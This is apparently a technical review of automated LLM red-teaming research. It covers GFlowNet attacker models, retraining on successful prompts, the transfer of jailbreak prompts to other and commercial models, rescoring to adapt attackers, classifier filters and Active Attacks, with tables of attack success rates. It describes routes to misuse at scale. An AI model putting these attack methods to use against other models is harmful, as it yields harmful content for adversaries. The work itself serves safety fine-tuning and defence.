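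The attacker can learn from stored prompts because the loss sets a condition for each prompt separately, regardless of who wrote it or when. Standard reinforcement learning estimates an average over the attacker's current output, so old samples distort the estimate as soon as the attacker changes. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) explains that this dependence on fresh samples can leave a model stuck on a poor solution or let it gain reward by producing less varied output.

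The store of old prompts probably matters more than the loss formula. Whitammer and colleagues prove that with fresh samples only, minimising their loss amounts to minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the penalised objective also does. Without old prompts or other outside samples, the two methods should therefore push an attacker in much the same direction.

Bartoldson and colleagues warn that a model's output can still collapse into a narrow range if only high-scoring prompts are chosen from the store, so their system sometimes favours high rewards and sometimes recent samples. They also let several processors write and score prompts while another trains the attacker, and report that this makes training at least four times faster. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't separate these two jobs as freely, because it keeps needing new prompts from the latest version of the attacker.

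### Retraining on everything that worked

The first stage worked well against GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7B, which had little protection, but much less well against safety-tuned victims. After GFlowNet training against Google's Gemma-2b-it, only 12% of the attacker's prompts succeeded. Lee and colleagues suspect the scores gave too little guidance because the victim refused almost everything.

An attacker with a low success rate at the end of training can still have produced many successful prompts. Over 5,000 steps, it writes roughly 320,000 new prompts. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, 9,021 of them, or about 3%, had a log-probability above −100 under the reference model and drew replies that scored above 0.7.

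The second stage discards the trained attacker and goes back to the model from which training began. It then fine-tunes that model to raise the probability of the stored successes $\mathcal{D}$, by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\log p_\theta(x).$$

This loss contains no scores and no $\beta$, so every prompt that passed the tests counts equally. In the three-prompt example, the attacker would generate the prompts scoring 0.9 and 0.8 half the time each, whatever $\beta$ the developer had chosen earlier. The two wordy prompts would also pass and would count as much as the short one.

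The second stage also removes the need to learn from many failures, because it trains the attacker only on prompts that worked. In the first stage, the attacker has to match a target over all possible text, most of which the victim handles safely. After the second stage, 63% of its prompts succeeded against Llama-2-7b-chat.

Lee and colleagues tested how much $\beta$ still mattered by trying values from 0.01 to 0.1, and also 1. After the first stage alone, the attacker's prompts were either effective or varied, depending on the value. Across the range, the retrained attacker's prompts were both reasonably effective and varied. So $\beta$ still affects which prompts the first stage discovers, but a developer no longer has to find a value that also makes a good final attacker.

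One possible drawback is memorisation. With the settings Lee and colleagues give, retraining against Llama-2-7b-chat passes through the 9,021 prompts more than 200 times, so some of the attacker's later prompts may be near-copies of stored ones. That wouldn't matter much to a developer who only wants data for safety fine-tuning, but it would matter more to someone who expected the attacker to keep finding new weaknesses.

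It's also unclear how much of the benefit depends on the GFlowNet. Perez and colleagues had already fine-tuned an attacker on its successes in 2022. To test the importance of the first stage, Lee and colleagues replaced it with Hong and colleagues' novelty method. That method failed against Llama-2-7b-chat, leaving no successful prompts to retrain on. They conclude that a method like GFlowNet training is crucial for collecting effective prompts.

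This conclusion seems too strong. In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-2, given five example prompts but no further training, succeeded against Llama-2-7b-chat 8% of the time. At that rate, 320,000 attempts would produce about 26,000 successes. Many might be repetitive or fall short of the 0.7 threshold, but retraining on the rest would have been an informative comparison and taken little compute.

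### Success, variety and cost

Lee and colleagues compared the two-stage method with five others, always using GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, as the attacker. Except where they only gave GPT-2 examples in its prompt, they first fine-tuned it on 3,003 harmful prompts from two public collections. The success rates below are for attacks on Gemma-2b-it, averaged over five runs.

| Method | How the attacker learns | Attack success rate |
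|---|---|---|
| Examples only | Reads five harmful prompts and writes another | 18% |
| Imitation | Fine-tuning on the 3,003 prompts and nothing more | 4% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | Maximises the penalised score | 98% |
| Novelty rewards | Hong and colleagues' method | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | Samples in proportion to reward | 12% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | Retrains on the stored successes | 85% |

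A second table in the same paper gives 27% and 15% for the first two methods, so those rates are uncertain, but the gap between them and the two-stage method is large either way.

The 98% for plain reinforcement learning comes from an attacker that had come to write nearly the same prompt every time. The attackers that imitated or read examples wrote varied prompts that mostly failed. Only the two-stage method combined high variety, measured by average cosine distance, with a high success rate across the victim models. Many of its prompts also worked on models it had not been trained against. The distance measure can be misleading, though, and Yun and colleagues later found that this attacker's prompts were concentrated in a few kinds of harm.

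Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GPT-2 succeeded 81% of the time, and a larger attacker, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, succeeded 93% of the time. Lee and colleagues report significant improvements in both success and variety, but the average distance, which measures variety, rose only from 0.829 to 0.833, too little to matter in practice.

The two-stage method also took less than half as long to train as plain reinforcement learning or the novelty method. These are the costs of training against Llama-2-7b-chat:

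| Method | Training time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 127 hours | 78 GB |
| Novelty rewards | 103 hours | 80 GB |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 42 hours | 78 GB |
| GFlowNet, second stage | 2 hours | 37 GB |

Reusing stored prompts probably accounts for much of the computation saved in the first stage, because they already have scores. For each new prompt, the victim has to reply five times and the harm classifier has to score every reply. The second stage needs neither the victim nor the classifier while it runs.

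The gain from training also appears with newer models. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen3 attacker with 1.7 billion parameters against Gemma 3 with 4 billion. After imitation alone, 8% of the attacker's prompts succeeded. After both GFlowNet stages, 79% did, and the average similarity between prompts had fallen from 0.62 to 0.54. They didn't report the two stages separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

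Ozcam and colleagues also found that the prompts Lee and colleagues had used to start their attacker were mostly hate speech and included many near-duplicates. The attacker improved in both English and Turkish when they removed similar prompts and added 600 of their own, so even a method designed for variety depends on the examples it starts from.

### Six victims against six attackers

A varied attacker is useful for defence only if fine-tuning on its prompts makes a victim model safer. To test whether it does, Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each of the six methods and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it to refuse each set. They then attacked every copy with every method. This was an early form of the cross-attack test that Yun and colleagues later used to compare pairs of methods.

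The attack success rates for four of the attackers were as follows:

| Victim fine-tuned on prompts from | Imitation | Examples only | GFlowNet, first stage | GFlowNet, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method (original victim) | 3.9% | 18.3% | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| Imitation | 0.5% | 18.5% | 11.9% | 92.3% |
| Examples only | 0.5% | 15.2% | 10.8% | 82.5% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 17.2% | 11.1% | 81.1% |
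| GFlowNet, first stage | 0.5% | 17.7% | 11.1% | 88.1% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 0.02% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |

Only the victim in the last row became much safer overall. It resisted the attacker it had trained against, and the success rate of the attacker that was only given examples fell from 18.3% to 1.7%. The other victims stayed almost as vulnerable to the two-stage attacker as the original model was.

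Some victim models barely learned to resist the attacks they were trained on. Fine-tuning on the first-stage GFlowNet's prompts reduced that attacker's success only from 11.6% to 11.1%, probably because few of those 1,024 prompts had worked in the first place. At the measured rates, the set contained about 120 effective prompts, compared with about 870 in the two-stage attacker's set. This gap could explain much of why the two-stage set produced a stronger defence, which Lee and colleagues credit to the variety of its prompts.

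Plain reinforcement learning is a better test of whether variety matters, because nearly all of its 1,024 prompts were effective but they were almost identical. Such copies of one successful attack evidently can't replace a varied set. The victim trained on them still failed against 81% of the two-stage attacker's prompts, compared with 3.8% for the victim trained on the two-stage attacker's own prompts.

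Some of the published numbers look wrong, however. Lee and colleagues report that plain reinforcement learning's attacks worked 98% of the time on the original victim but never on any of the six fine-tuned ones. Although fine-tuning might have blocked that attacker's one prompt, the prompt should still have worked on the victim fine-tuned on the novelty method's prompts. That victim's other rates are nearly the same as the original's, apart from two entries that appear to be swapped. The zeros for this attacker are therefore poor evidence of a successful defence. The novelty method's attacks also scored zero against every victim, but this is expected because they had never succeeded against the original.

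Fine-tuning on the two-stage attacker's prompts changed the victim's general ability very little. Its score on the MMLU exam went from 36.1% to 35.8%, and on a set of school science questions from 40.4% to 39.3%. On arithmetic problems it rose from 0.8% to 1.4%, though the initial score was so low that it had little room to fall. None of the tests measured over-refusal. This is a real possibility after training on 1,024 refusals, especially since about 15% of the prompts the victim learned to refuse had not drawn harmful replies.

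## 2024: attacks that work on other models, and a warning of misuse

The two-stage attacker's prompts, which made Gemma-2b-it safer, also drew harmful replies from models the attacker had not been trained against. Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, had each attacker write 1,024 prompts, and sent those prompts unchanged to ten other models. The table gives the attack success rates as judged by Llama Guard.

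| Model attacked | Examples only | Plain reinforcement learning | GFlowNet, first stage | GFlowNet, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b-it (the attackers' own victim) | 18.3% | 98.5% | 11.6% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-1.1-2b-it | 17.5% | 0% | 12.3% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-7b-it | 24.9% | 0% | 14.7% | 67.8% |
| Starling-7b-beta | 27.3% | 0% | 20.8% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 25.5% | 90.8% | 43.6% | 66.6% |
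| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 19.6% | 0% | 11.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3-70b-instruct | 20.3% | 0% | 13.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | 8.5% | 0% | 6.2% | 30.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 8.1% | 0% | 5.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 7.9% | 0% | 4.5% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 7.7% | 0% | 4.6% | 22.9% |

The two-stage attacker did worse on every new model than on its own victim, and much worse on some. The "examples only" column suggests that most of the variation comes from how well each model is protected. The attacker in that column had no training against any victim, so its success rate shows how readily a model answers ordinary harmful requests. On all ten models, the two-stage attacker succeeded between 2.5 and 4.4 times as often as the "examples only" attacker. The fall from 68% on Gemma-7b-it to 27% on Llama-2-7b-chat mostly reflects Llama 2's greater tendency to refuse. The highest ratio,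 4.4, was for Gemma-1.1-2b-it, an updated version of the two-stage attacker's own victim.

The four models with the lowest rates also stand out in a much larger study, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and victims. More capable victims generally resisted attacks better, but the three Llama 2 chat models and Llama-3-8B were far more robust than their capability would predict, unlike later Llama models.

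### What variety adds

Plain reinforcement learning produced near-identical prompts, which failed completely on nine of the new models but worked 91% of the time on Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2. One would expect such uneven results from prompts that all exploit the same weakness, since some new models will not have it.

Suppose that any weakness in one model has a 30% chance of existing in another. An attacker model that exploits only one weakness will almost always succeed on 30% of new models and never on the rest. One that exploits a hundred unrelated weaknesses equally often will succeed about 30% of the time on almost every new model. Averaged over many models, the two have the same success rate. But someone who tries ten of the hundred attacks on a new model has a $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%, chance that at least one works, compared with 30% for someone with only one attack. Real weaknesses overlap,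 so the true advantage is smaller.

So variety mainly makes transfer more dependable. A set of prompts that covers many weaknesses is useful to an adversary who doesn't know which ones the next model will have. It also makes good training data for a closely related reason, since the developer can't tell which weaknesses the next attacker will exploit.

Lee and colleagues' table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. They report averages over five runs, but the standard deviation for plain reinforcement learning on Mistral is only 0.8 percentage points. Five separately trained attackers would probably have settled on different prompts, some of which would have failed on Mistral, so the results would have varied more. The runs may instead have been five batches of prompts from one attacker, in which case the whole column depends on one prompt.

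A later experiment gives a better test. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, trained a GFlowNet attacker based on Lee and colleagues' code and a modified version designed to avoid mode collapse. The victim in training was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and both attackers succeeded against it more than 90% of the time. Kwon and colleagues also grouped similar prompts together and counted the distinct successful attacks among 1,024 prompts. The original attacker had about 18 and the modified one 134. They then sent the prompts to newer models:

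| Model attacked | Original: success | Original: distinct attacks | Modified: success | Modified: distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 11% | 3 | 15% | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 32% | 6 | 15% | 52 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 3% | 3 | 18% | 37 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 31% | 6 | 51% | 90 |

(The published table labels the rates for the last two models as percentages but evidently prints fractions, since 37 distinct successes out of 1,024 can't be 0.18%.)

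The more varied attacker had the lower success rate on Llama 3.2 but found more than eight times as many distinct attacks. The original attacker's 32% success rate is also very uncertain, with a spread of 32 points either way over three training runs. An attacker with few distinct prompts can do very well on a new model or fail almost entirely, depending on which prompts it happened to learn.

Developers can also use transfer for defence. Yun and colleagues collected prompts by attacking Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and used them to fine-tune nine other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The nine models had defence rates between 97% and 99% after fine-tuning on prompts from their Active Attacks method. After fine-tuning on prompts from a GFlowNet attacker, which covered fewer kinds of harm, the rates ranged from 56% to nearly 100% and averaged 77%. This could save a developer from having to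 run an attacker against each large model. However, Yun and colleagues tested these defences only with attacks developed on the small model. An attacker trained directly against a larger model might find weaknesses that the small one doesn't have.

### Why models share weaknesses

Lee and colleagues suggest that models fail in the same ways because developers train them on similar web text and use similar safety methods. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a more precise explanation in the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt.

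They compared 20 downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how alike two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. Using harmless prompts kept the models' refusal training from affecting the measure. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest to it in each model. They divided the number of prompts that appeared on both lists by the number of different prompts across the two lists. If the lists share 50 prompts, they contain 150 different prompts, and the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

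They then tested 10,329 known attack prompts on every model, with ten replies to each. How strongly an attack worked on the first model and how similar the two models' representations were both predicted whether it would transfer. Very similar models always shared many weaknesses, but some dissimilar models did too, so similarity can't fully explain the overlap. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

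Angell and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses come from how models represent text, rather than from safety training. *AnchorRep* (2026), by contrast, cites insufficient safety training as the cause of a related kind of transfer, in which one attack works for many different requests to the same model. These views are partly compatible. Similar representations could explain why two models initially have the same weaknesses, while safety training affects how many of them remain. The unusually robust early Llama models suggest that training can make a large difference.

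Attacks also seem to transfer better from well-protected models to less protected ones than in the other direction. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* for a different type of attack, which adds nonsense text to a request. These attacks transferred between requests mainly when they moved the model's internal state away from the pattern associated with refusal, and whether the requests had similar meanings mattered little.

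*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same asymmetry from a public competition between human attackers, and finds that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. But competitions can exaggerate transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) points out that participants may adapt a successful attack from one model to another. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by sending every model the same prompts.

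### GPT-4o and newer models

Lee and colleagues also tried their method on a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat and had it write five sets of 1,024 prompts. On average, 65% of the prompts succeeded against GPT-4o, slightly more than the 63% rate against Llama-2-7b-chat, the model the attacker had trained against.

Lee and colleagues' attacker succeeded despite being as small as GPT-2, whereas Panfilov and colleagues found that success falls sharply once the victim is more capable than the attacker. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues' attacker, unlike Panfilov and colleagues' attackers, had trained on a victim's replies and could request anything that the classifier would count as harmful, rather than having to obtain answers to fixed requests from a benchmark. A weak model can probably get a strong model to answer some harmful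 request much more easily than a particular one.

The replies may also not have been very harmful. Lee and colleagues list some of this attacker's successes on Llama-2-7b-chat. One reply, which Llama Guard scored at 0.96, gives general advice on growing marijuana at home, which is legal in some places. Another, scored at 0.85, explains how fake jackets might benefit shops that sell alcohol. If many of the successes on GPT-4o were like these, the 65% overstates the danger. Angell and colleagues had a similar problem in their own work, where weaker judges greatly overestimated transfer because they often counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. There is also no result for untrained GPT-2 on GPT-4o, so it's hard to tell how much the training contributed.

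Developers have since replaced these models, but attacks still transfer. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) reports that an attacker trained only against a Llama model with one billion parameters had an average success rate of 81.5% on twelve models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), Yin, Jin and colleagues trained a prompt injection attacker against GPT-5.6-Terra. Within ten tries, it succeeded in 45% of test cases on that model and, without further training, in 47% on GPT-6-Luna. These rates aren't comparable with the 2024 ones, because the attacks have different aims and Yin and colleagues allow ten tries. Their results do show that an attacker trained against one recent commercial model can work just as well on a newer one. In the same study, earlier reinforcement learning methods failed completely against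 the two GPT-5.6 models, so the small attackers of 2024 might well achieve nothing today.

### Adapting an attacker by rescoring its prompts

When prompts are transferred directly, many that worked on the old victim fail on the new one. Lee and colleagues found a way to adapt the attacker that takes little computation. They send the prompts stored during the first stage to the new victim, score its replies, and select the prompts that now pass the threshold of 0.7. They reuse the naturalness scores, which don't depend on the victim. They then repeat only the second stage, using the selected prompts.

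Suppose three stored prompts scored 0.95, 0.88 and 0.40 on the old victim and score 0.02, 0.81 and 0.90 on the new one. The first drops out of the training data, the second stays, and the third joins even though it failed before. Without rescoring, the attacker would keep writing prompts like the first and would not be trained on the third.

Lee and colleagues adapted the Gemma-2b-it attacker to five other models in this way, including Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8b-instruct, and got clearly higher success rates than with direct transfer. The retraining takes only about two hours, not counting the rescoring. Rescoring roughly 320,000 stored prompts with five replies each would require 1.6 million replies, about as many as the first stage needs. Rescoring should still be much faster than the first stage, because a developer can generate all the replies in parallel and doesn't have to train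 an attacker at the same time.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found that strategies learned against one model worked better on another than random choices did. It suggests that reusing strategies may help most when the new victim model refuses almost everything, because an attacker starting from scratch would have few successes to learn from.

Rescoring is more practical for developers than for outsiders. An outsider would have to send a huge number of suspicious prompts to a company's service, and the company might notice and block the account. Direct transfer is the more worrying route to misuse, because an adversary can train an attacker model privately against a downloaded model and send the commercial model only the finished prompts.

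### The warning and the proposed filter

Perez and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that adversaries could automate attacks on commercial models. Lee and colleagues warned of their own attacker that "our method can be misused to attack commercial LLMs at scale", and supported the warning with measured transfer rates. They propose filtering out harmful replies with the classifier used to train the attacker.

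An attack counts as a success only if Llama Guard scores the reply above 0.5, so a filter that blocks every such reply would by definition reduce the measured success rate on GPT-4o from 65% to zero. This isn't evidence that the filter would stop all harmful replies.

The filter can't block harmful replies that the classifier mistakes for safe ones. In Meta's tests of Llama Guard 2, the rate of such mistakes ranged from 4% to 28%, depending on the category of harm. An attacker rewarded by the same classifier gets little reward for eliciting these replies, so its attacks reveal little about them. An attacker trained with a different classifier might elicit more of them.

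The evidence on this is limited but fairly encouraging for the filter. The attacker that Lee and colleagues trained on the older RoBERTa classifier found different prompts, but in the printed examples RoBERTa had mistaken refusals for harmful replies. Kwon and colleagues trained their attackers on Llama Guard 3 and then judged the results with ShieldGemma, a Google classifier. The original GFlowNet attacker's success rate fell only from 94% to 91%, and the modified one's rose from 93% to 94%. If both classifiers scored the same prompts, ShieldGemma must have flagged at least nine in ten of the attacks that Llama Guard 3 counted as successes, so a ShieldGemma filter would have stopped most of them.

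Catching 90% of harmful replies may not be enough against an automated attacker. If someone sends 10,000 prompts and 65% of them work, 650 harmful replies still get through. Kwon and colleagues also tested only one pair of classifiers in one direction, and two classifiers that agree on most attacks can miss the same harmful replies. A filter would also block harmless replies to ordinary users, such as the gardening advice that Llama Guard scored at 0.96.

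Angell and colleagues also favour external classifiers, partly because developers can inspect and upgrade them without retraining the main model. This is an advantage for a company that runs its model on its own servers, where it can check every reply. It doesn't help with the ten other models in Lee and colleagues' main transfer experiment, which people can all download and run without a filter. For such models, Kwon and colleagues' advice to find weaknesses and fine-tune against them before release seems more useful, although it doesn't protect copies that people have already downloaded.

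## 2025 and 2026: pushing attackers beyond the easy prompts

GFlowNet attackers vary their wording, but Yun and colleagues reported in September 2025 that they tend to stay within one or two kinds of harm. When they trained Lee and colleagues' attacker against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, all the examples they printed were questions about how to find out where somebody lives, such as a neighbour, a friend or a stranger. A victim fine-tuned on these prompts would learn about only one danger. The other attackers were even narrower. Plain reinforcement learning produced almost the same sentence about computer networks each time, and novelty rewards produced several sentences about weaknesses in networks.

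This can happen even if an attacker samples exactly in proportion to reward. Suppose a victim answers 1,000 privacy prompts that score 0.9 and only 10 hateful prompts that score 0.8, all equally natural. At $\beta=0.1$, each privacy prompt has a weight of $e^9$, or about 8,103, and each hateful one a weight of $e^8$, or about 2,981. The ten hateful prompts together get 0.4% of the total weight, so a set of 1,024 prompts for safety fine-tuning would contain about four of them. A real attacker may do worse, because it learns from the prompts it has already found, and it finds the easy ones first.

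### Counting kinds of harm

Lee and colleagues measured variety by the average cosine distance between the prompts' embeddings, which grows with any change of subject. For example, a question about a neighbour's address and one about a tourist's hotel room have somewhat distant embeddings, although both threaten somebody's privacy. A set of prompts can therefore have a high average distance even if it contains only one kind of harm.

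Yun and colleagues proposed a second measure, the *categorical distance*. Llama Guard 2 assigns each prompt to one of its eleven categories of harm, or to a twelfth category for prompts it considers harmless. Each prompt then becomes a list of twelve numbers, with a one for its category and zeros elsewhere. The cosine distance between two such lists is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they differ, so the average over all pairs is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories. If $q_c$ is the share of prompts in category $c$, then for a large set this is

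$$D_{\text{cat}}=1-\sum_c q_c^2.$$

An attacker that writes only privacy prompts scores 0, however much it varies them. One that spreads its prompts evenly over six categories scores 0.83. An attacker with 90% of its prompts about privacy and 2% in each of five other categories scores only 0.19.

Failed attacks can raise the measure. For example, an attacker whose prompts are half about privacy and half harmless scores 0.5. Yun and colleagues plot the measure against the attack success rate, which makes such cases visible. The GFlowNet and novelty attackers had little variety by this measure, despite fairly high embedding distances.

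### Five attackers in a row

Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, changes the victim so that easy prompts stop earning a reward. It works as follows.

1. Train an attacker against the victim for 1,000 steps, with the same GFlowNet loss and store of past prompts that Lee and colleagues used.
2. Copy every prompt that scores above a threshold into a permanent collection. This keeps the early discoveries when the attacker's own store is later emptied.
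3. Fine-tune the victim to refuse everything in the collection. The known prompts now earn almost nothing. In the example above, suppose the fine-tuning lowers the score of the privacy prompts to 0.05 and leaves the hateful ones at 0.8. The hateful prompts' share of the ideal attacker's output then rises from 0.4% to about 95%.
4. Discard the attacker and start again from a copy of the original. The old attacker has learned to write privacy prompts and would be slow to try anything else.
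5. Empty the attacker's store. Its scores came from the old victim, so they would go on teaching the new attacker prompts that no longer work.
6. Repeat until five attackers have been through training, with four rounds of victim fine-tuning between them.
7. Fine-tune one last attacker on the whole collection, as in Lee and colleagues' second stage, and have it write 1,024 prompts. Use these to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original victim. It learns from all the discoveries together, which avoids any bias from the order in which the attackers made them.

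The first attacker finds the easiest weaknesses, and each later one has to look for harder ones.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning the victim would not be enough without the resets. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, a single attacker kept its parameters for the whole run, and updating the victim only delayed the attacker's loss of variety. After 24 iterations, the attacker retained 55% of its original variety, compared with 52% against a fixed victim. By the end, more than four in five of its training prompts began with the same four words. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found a similar loss in three other runs with a learning victim, where the attacker ended with 61% to 63% of its original variety.

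However, the victim updates in those experiments were very light. Each used at most 64 successful attacks and took about 12 optimisation steps, while Yun and colleagues fine-tuned their victims for 200 steps with large batches. The missing resets and the light updates could each explain why the attackers' range of prompts still narrowed. A run without resets would have helped separate the two explanations, but Yun and colleagues do not report one.

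### Results on four victims

The attacker was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama Guard 2 judged the replies. Yun and colleagues gave every reinforcement learning method the same number of scored prompts, so each of their five attackers received a fifth of the usual training. They then fine-tuned each victim on one method's prompts and attacked it with all six methods. The table gives defence rates averaged over three runs.

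| Source of the fine-tuning prompts | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Gemma 3 (4B) | Mistral (7B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original victim) | 45.6% | 36.6% | 43.2% | 32.9% | 39.6% |
| Examples only | 49.2% | 65.5% | 44.1% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Imitation | 62.1% | 65.5% | 44.4% | 51.1% | 55.8% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 87.7% | 85.7% | 71.8% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Novelty rewards | 88.5% | 80.9% | 79.5% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
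| GFlowNet | 89.3% | 90.8% | 89.7% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The averages for the last two rows are 91.00% and 99.71% to two decimal places. Active Attacks was also much more consistent. On Gemma 3, its result varied by less than 0.1 percentage points between runs, while the GFlowNet result varied by about 14.

These averages make every method look somewhat better than it is, because the original victims already blocked 98% of the prompts from the two simplest attackers. They also include each method's own attacks. Without the prompts from Active Attacks, the last two rows average 94.8% and 99.7%, so the lead is smaller but still clear. Yun and colleagues emphasize a direct contest between the two methods more, in which the cross-attack success rates were 31.28% for Active Attacks and 0.07% for the plain GFlowNet.

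Fine-tuning the victim between rounds added only 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6%, to the 22 hours and 34 minutes spent training the attackers. Fine-tuning is quick because it doesn't require generating new attacks or scoring replies. The variety of the prompts rose with each round until it levelled off after five.

The method also improved attackers trained with plain reinforcement learning and with novelty rewards, so it doesn't depend on GFlowNets. Yun and colleagues also tried a larger attacker with 3 billion parameters. Its success rate was 97%, compared with 87% for the smaller one, but the average embedding distance fell from 0.78 to 0.65. With a different harm classifier, HarmAug-Guard, Active Attacks again beat the plain GFlowNet on both success rate and embedding distance. The evidence for this last result is shaky, though, because the paper reports identical success rates and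 spreads for Active Attacks with both classifiers, and one of the two entries may be a copying mistake.

### Six kinds of harm, some of them doubtful

Against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Active Attacks found prompts in six of Llama Guard 2's eleven categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, specialized advice, privacy, hate and sexual content. This range is much broader than the GFlowNet attacker's questions about addresses. But some of the examples printed as successes are harmless, and these tend to fall in the categories the older attackers missed.

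The question about treating tetanus is the only example of specialized advice from that experiment. The example for Llama 3.2 is a request for ways to keep other people off one's own computer network, and the example for Gemma 3 is a question about Spain's laws against assault. In another successful attack on Gemma 3, the attacker asked for a US senator's phone number, and the victim recommended the senator's official website.

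Active Attacks may encourage such finds. Once the victim refuses plainly harmful requests, harmless questions that the classifier misjudges are among the few prompts that still earn a reward. The evaluation settings probably add to the problem, because Yun and colleagues limited the victim's replies to 30 tokens, roughly two dozen words, so Llama Guard often judged little more than an opening sentence. A reply that begins by promising a list of methods may look harmful even if the list would have been useless or harmless.

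These errors matter for safety fine-tuning because the victim learns from them to refuse ordinary medical and legal questions. The six capability tests would not reveal these refusals. Five of the scores rose slightly, including TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which went from 24.1% to 27.3%. The sixth, Winogrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, fell from 52.5% to 51.9%.

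### Reusing the prompts on larger models

The table gives defence rates for each of the nine other models that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned on prompts collected from the small Qwen model. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, had a rate of 99.28% with the Active Attacks prompts and 70.51% with the GFlowNet prompts. The first results column covers prompts from an attacker that was only shown a few examples.

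| Model fine-tuned | Examples only | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 72.0% | 64.7% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 76.4% | 61.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 80.1% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 51.3% | 56.2% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 64.5% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 71.8% | 70.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 84.6% | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 88.4% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
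| Gemma 3 (27B) | 88.9% | 88.7% | 99.4% |

For every model except Llama 3.1, the GFlowNet prompts were about as useful as the "examples only" prompts, or less useful. This is surprising, since most of the "examples only" prompts had failed against the small model. Yun and colleagues don't give defence rates for these models before fine-tuning, but the similar results suggest that the larger models learned little from either set. Llama-3.3-70B probably blocked around 70% of the attacks even before fine-tuning. The larger models did learn something from the Active Attacks prompts, plausibly because of that set's breadth.

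The GFlowNet prompts did slightly better than Active Attacks on Llama 3.1. This is hard to explain, because they did badly on both a smaller and a larger related model.

### A training loss without the normalising constant

Kwon and colleagues blame the repetition on unstable training. Their May 2026 method, Stable-GFlowNet, leaves the victim model unchanged and replaces the attacker's loss function. They presented it at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, where Yun and colleagues also presented their method.

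The original loss needs a guess for $Z$, the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If the guess is wrong, training can push the attacker in the wrong direction, as *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023) had pointed out in work on scheduling computations. Take the earlier example in which the attacker writes the best prompt 99% of the time and should write it 73% of the time. With the right guess, the expression inside the squared loss is

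$$\log Z+\log p(x)-\log R(x)=\log\frac{0.99}{0.73}\approx 0.30.$$

The expression is positive, so training makes the prompt less likely. If the guess for $\log Z$ is too low by 1, the expression becomes −0.70, and training makes the prompt *more* likely even though the attacker already overuses it.

Kwon and colleagues avoid the guess by comparing two prompts at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2)=\left(\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2.$$

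If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, and one can check this without knowing $Z$. In the example, the attacker writes the best prompt 99% of the time and the second-best 1% of the time, a ratio of 99. Based on their rewards, the ratio should be about 2.7, so training makes the best prompt less likely and the second-best more likely.

The new loss has the same ideal solution as the old one. With $f(x)=\log p(x)-\log R(x)$, the loss is $(f(x_1)-f(x_2))^2$. If the attacker writes both prompts independently, the average loss is twice the variance of $f$. A variance of zero means $f$ equals some constant $C$ for every prompt the attacker can write, so $p(x)=e^{C}R(x)$. Probabilities sum to one, so $e^{C}$ must be $1/Z$.

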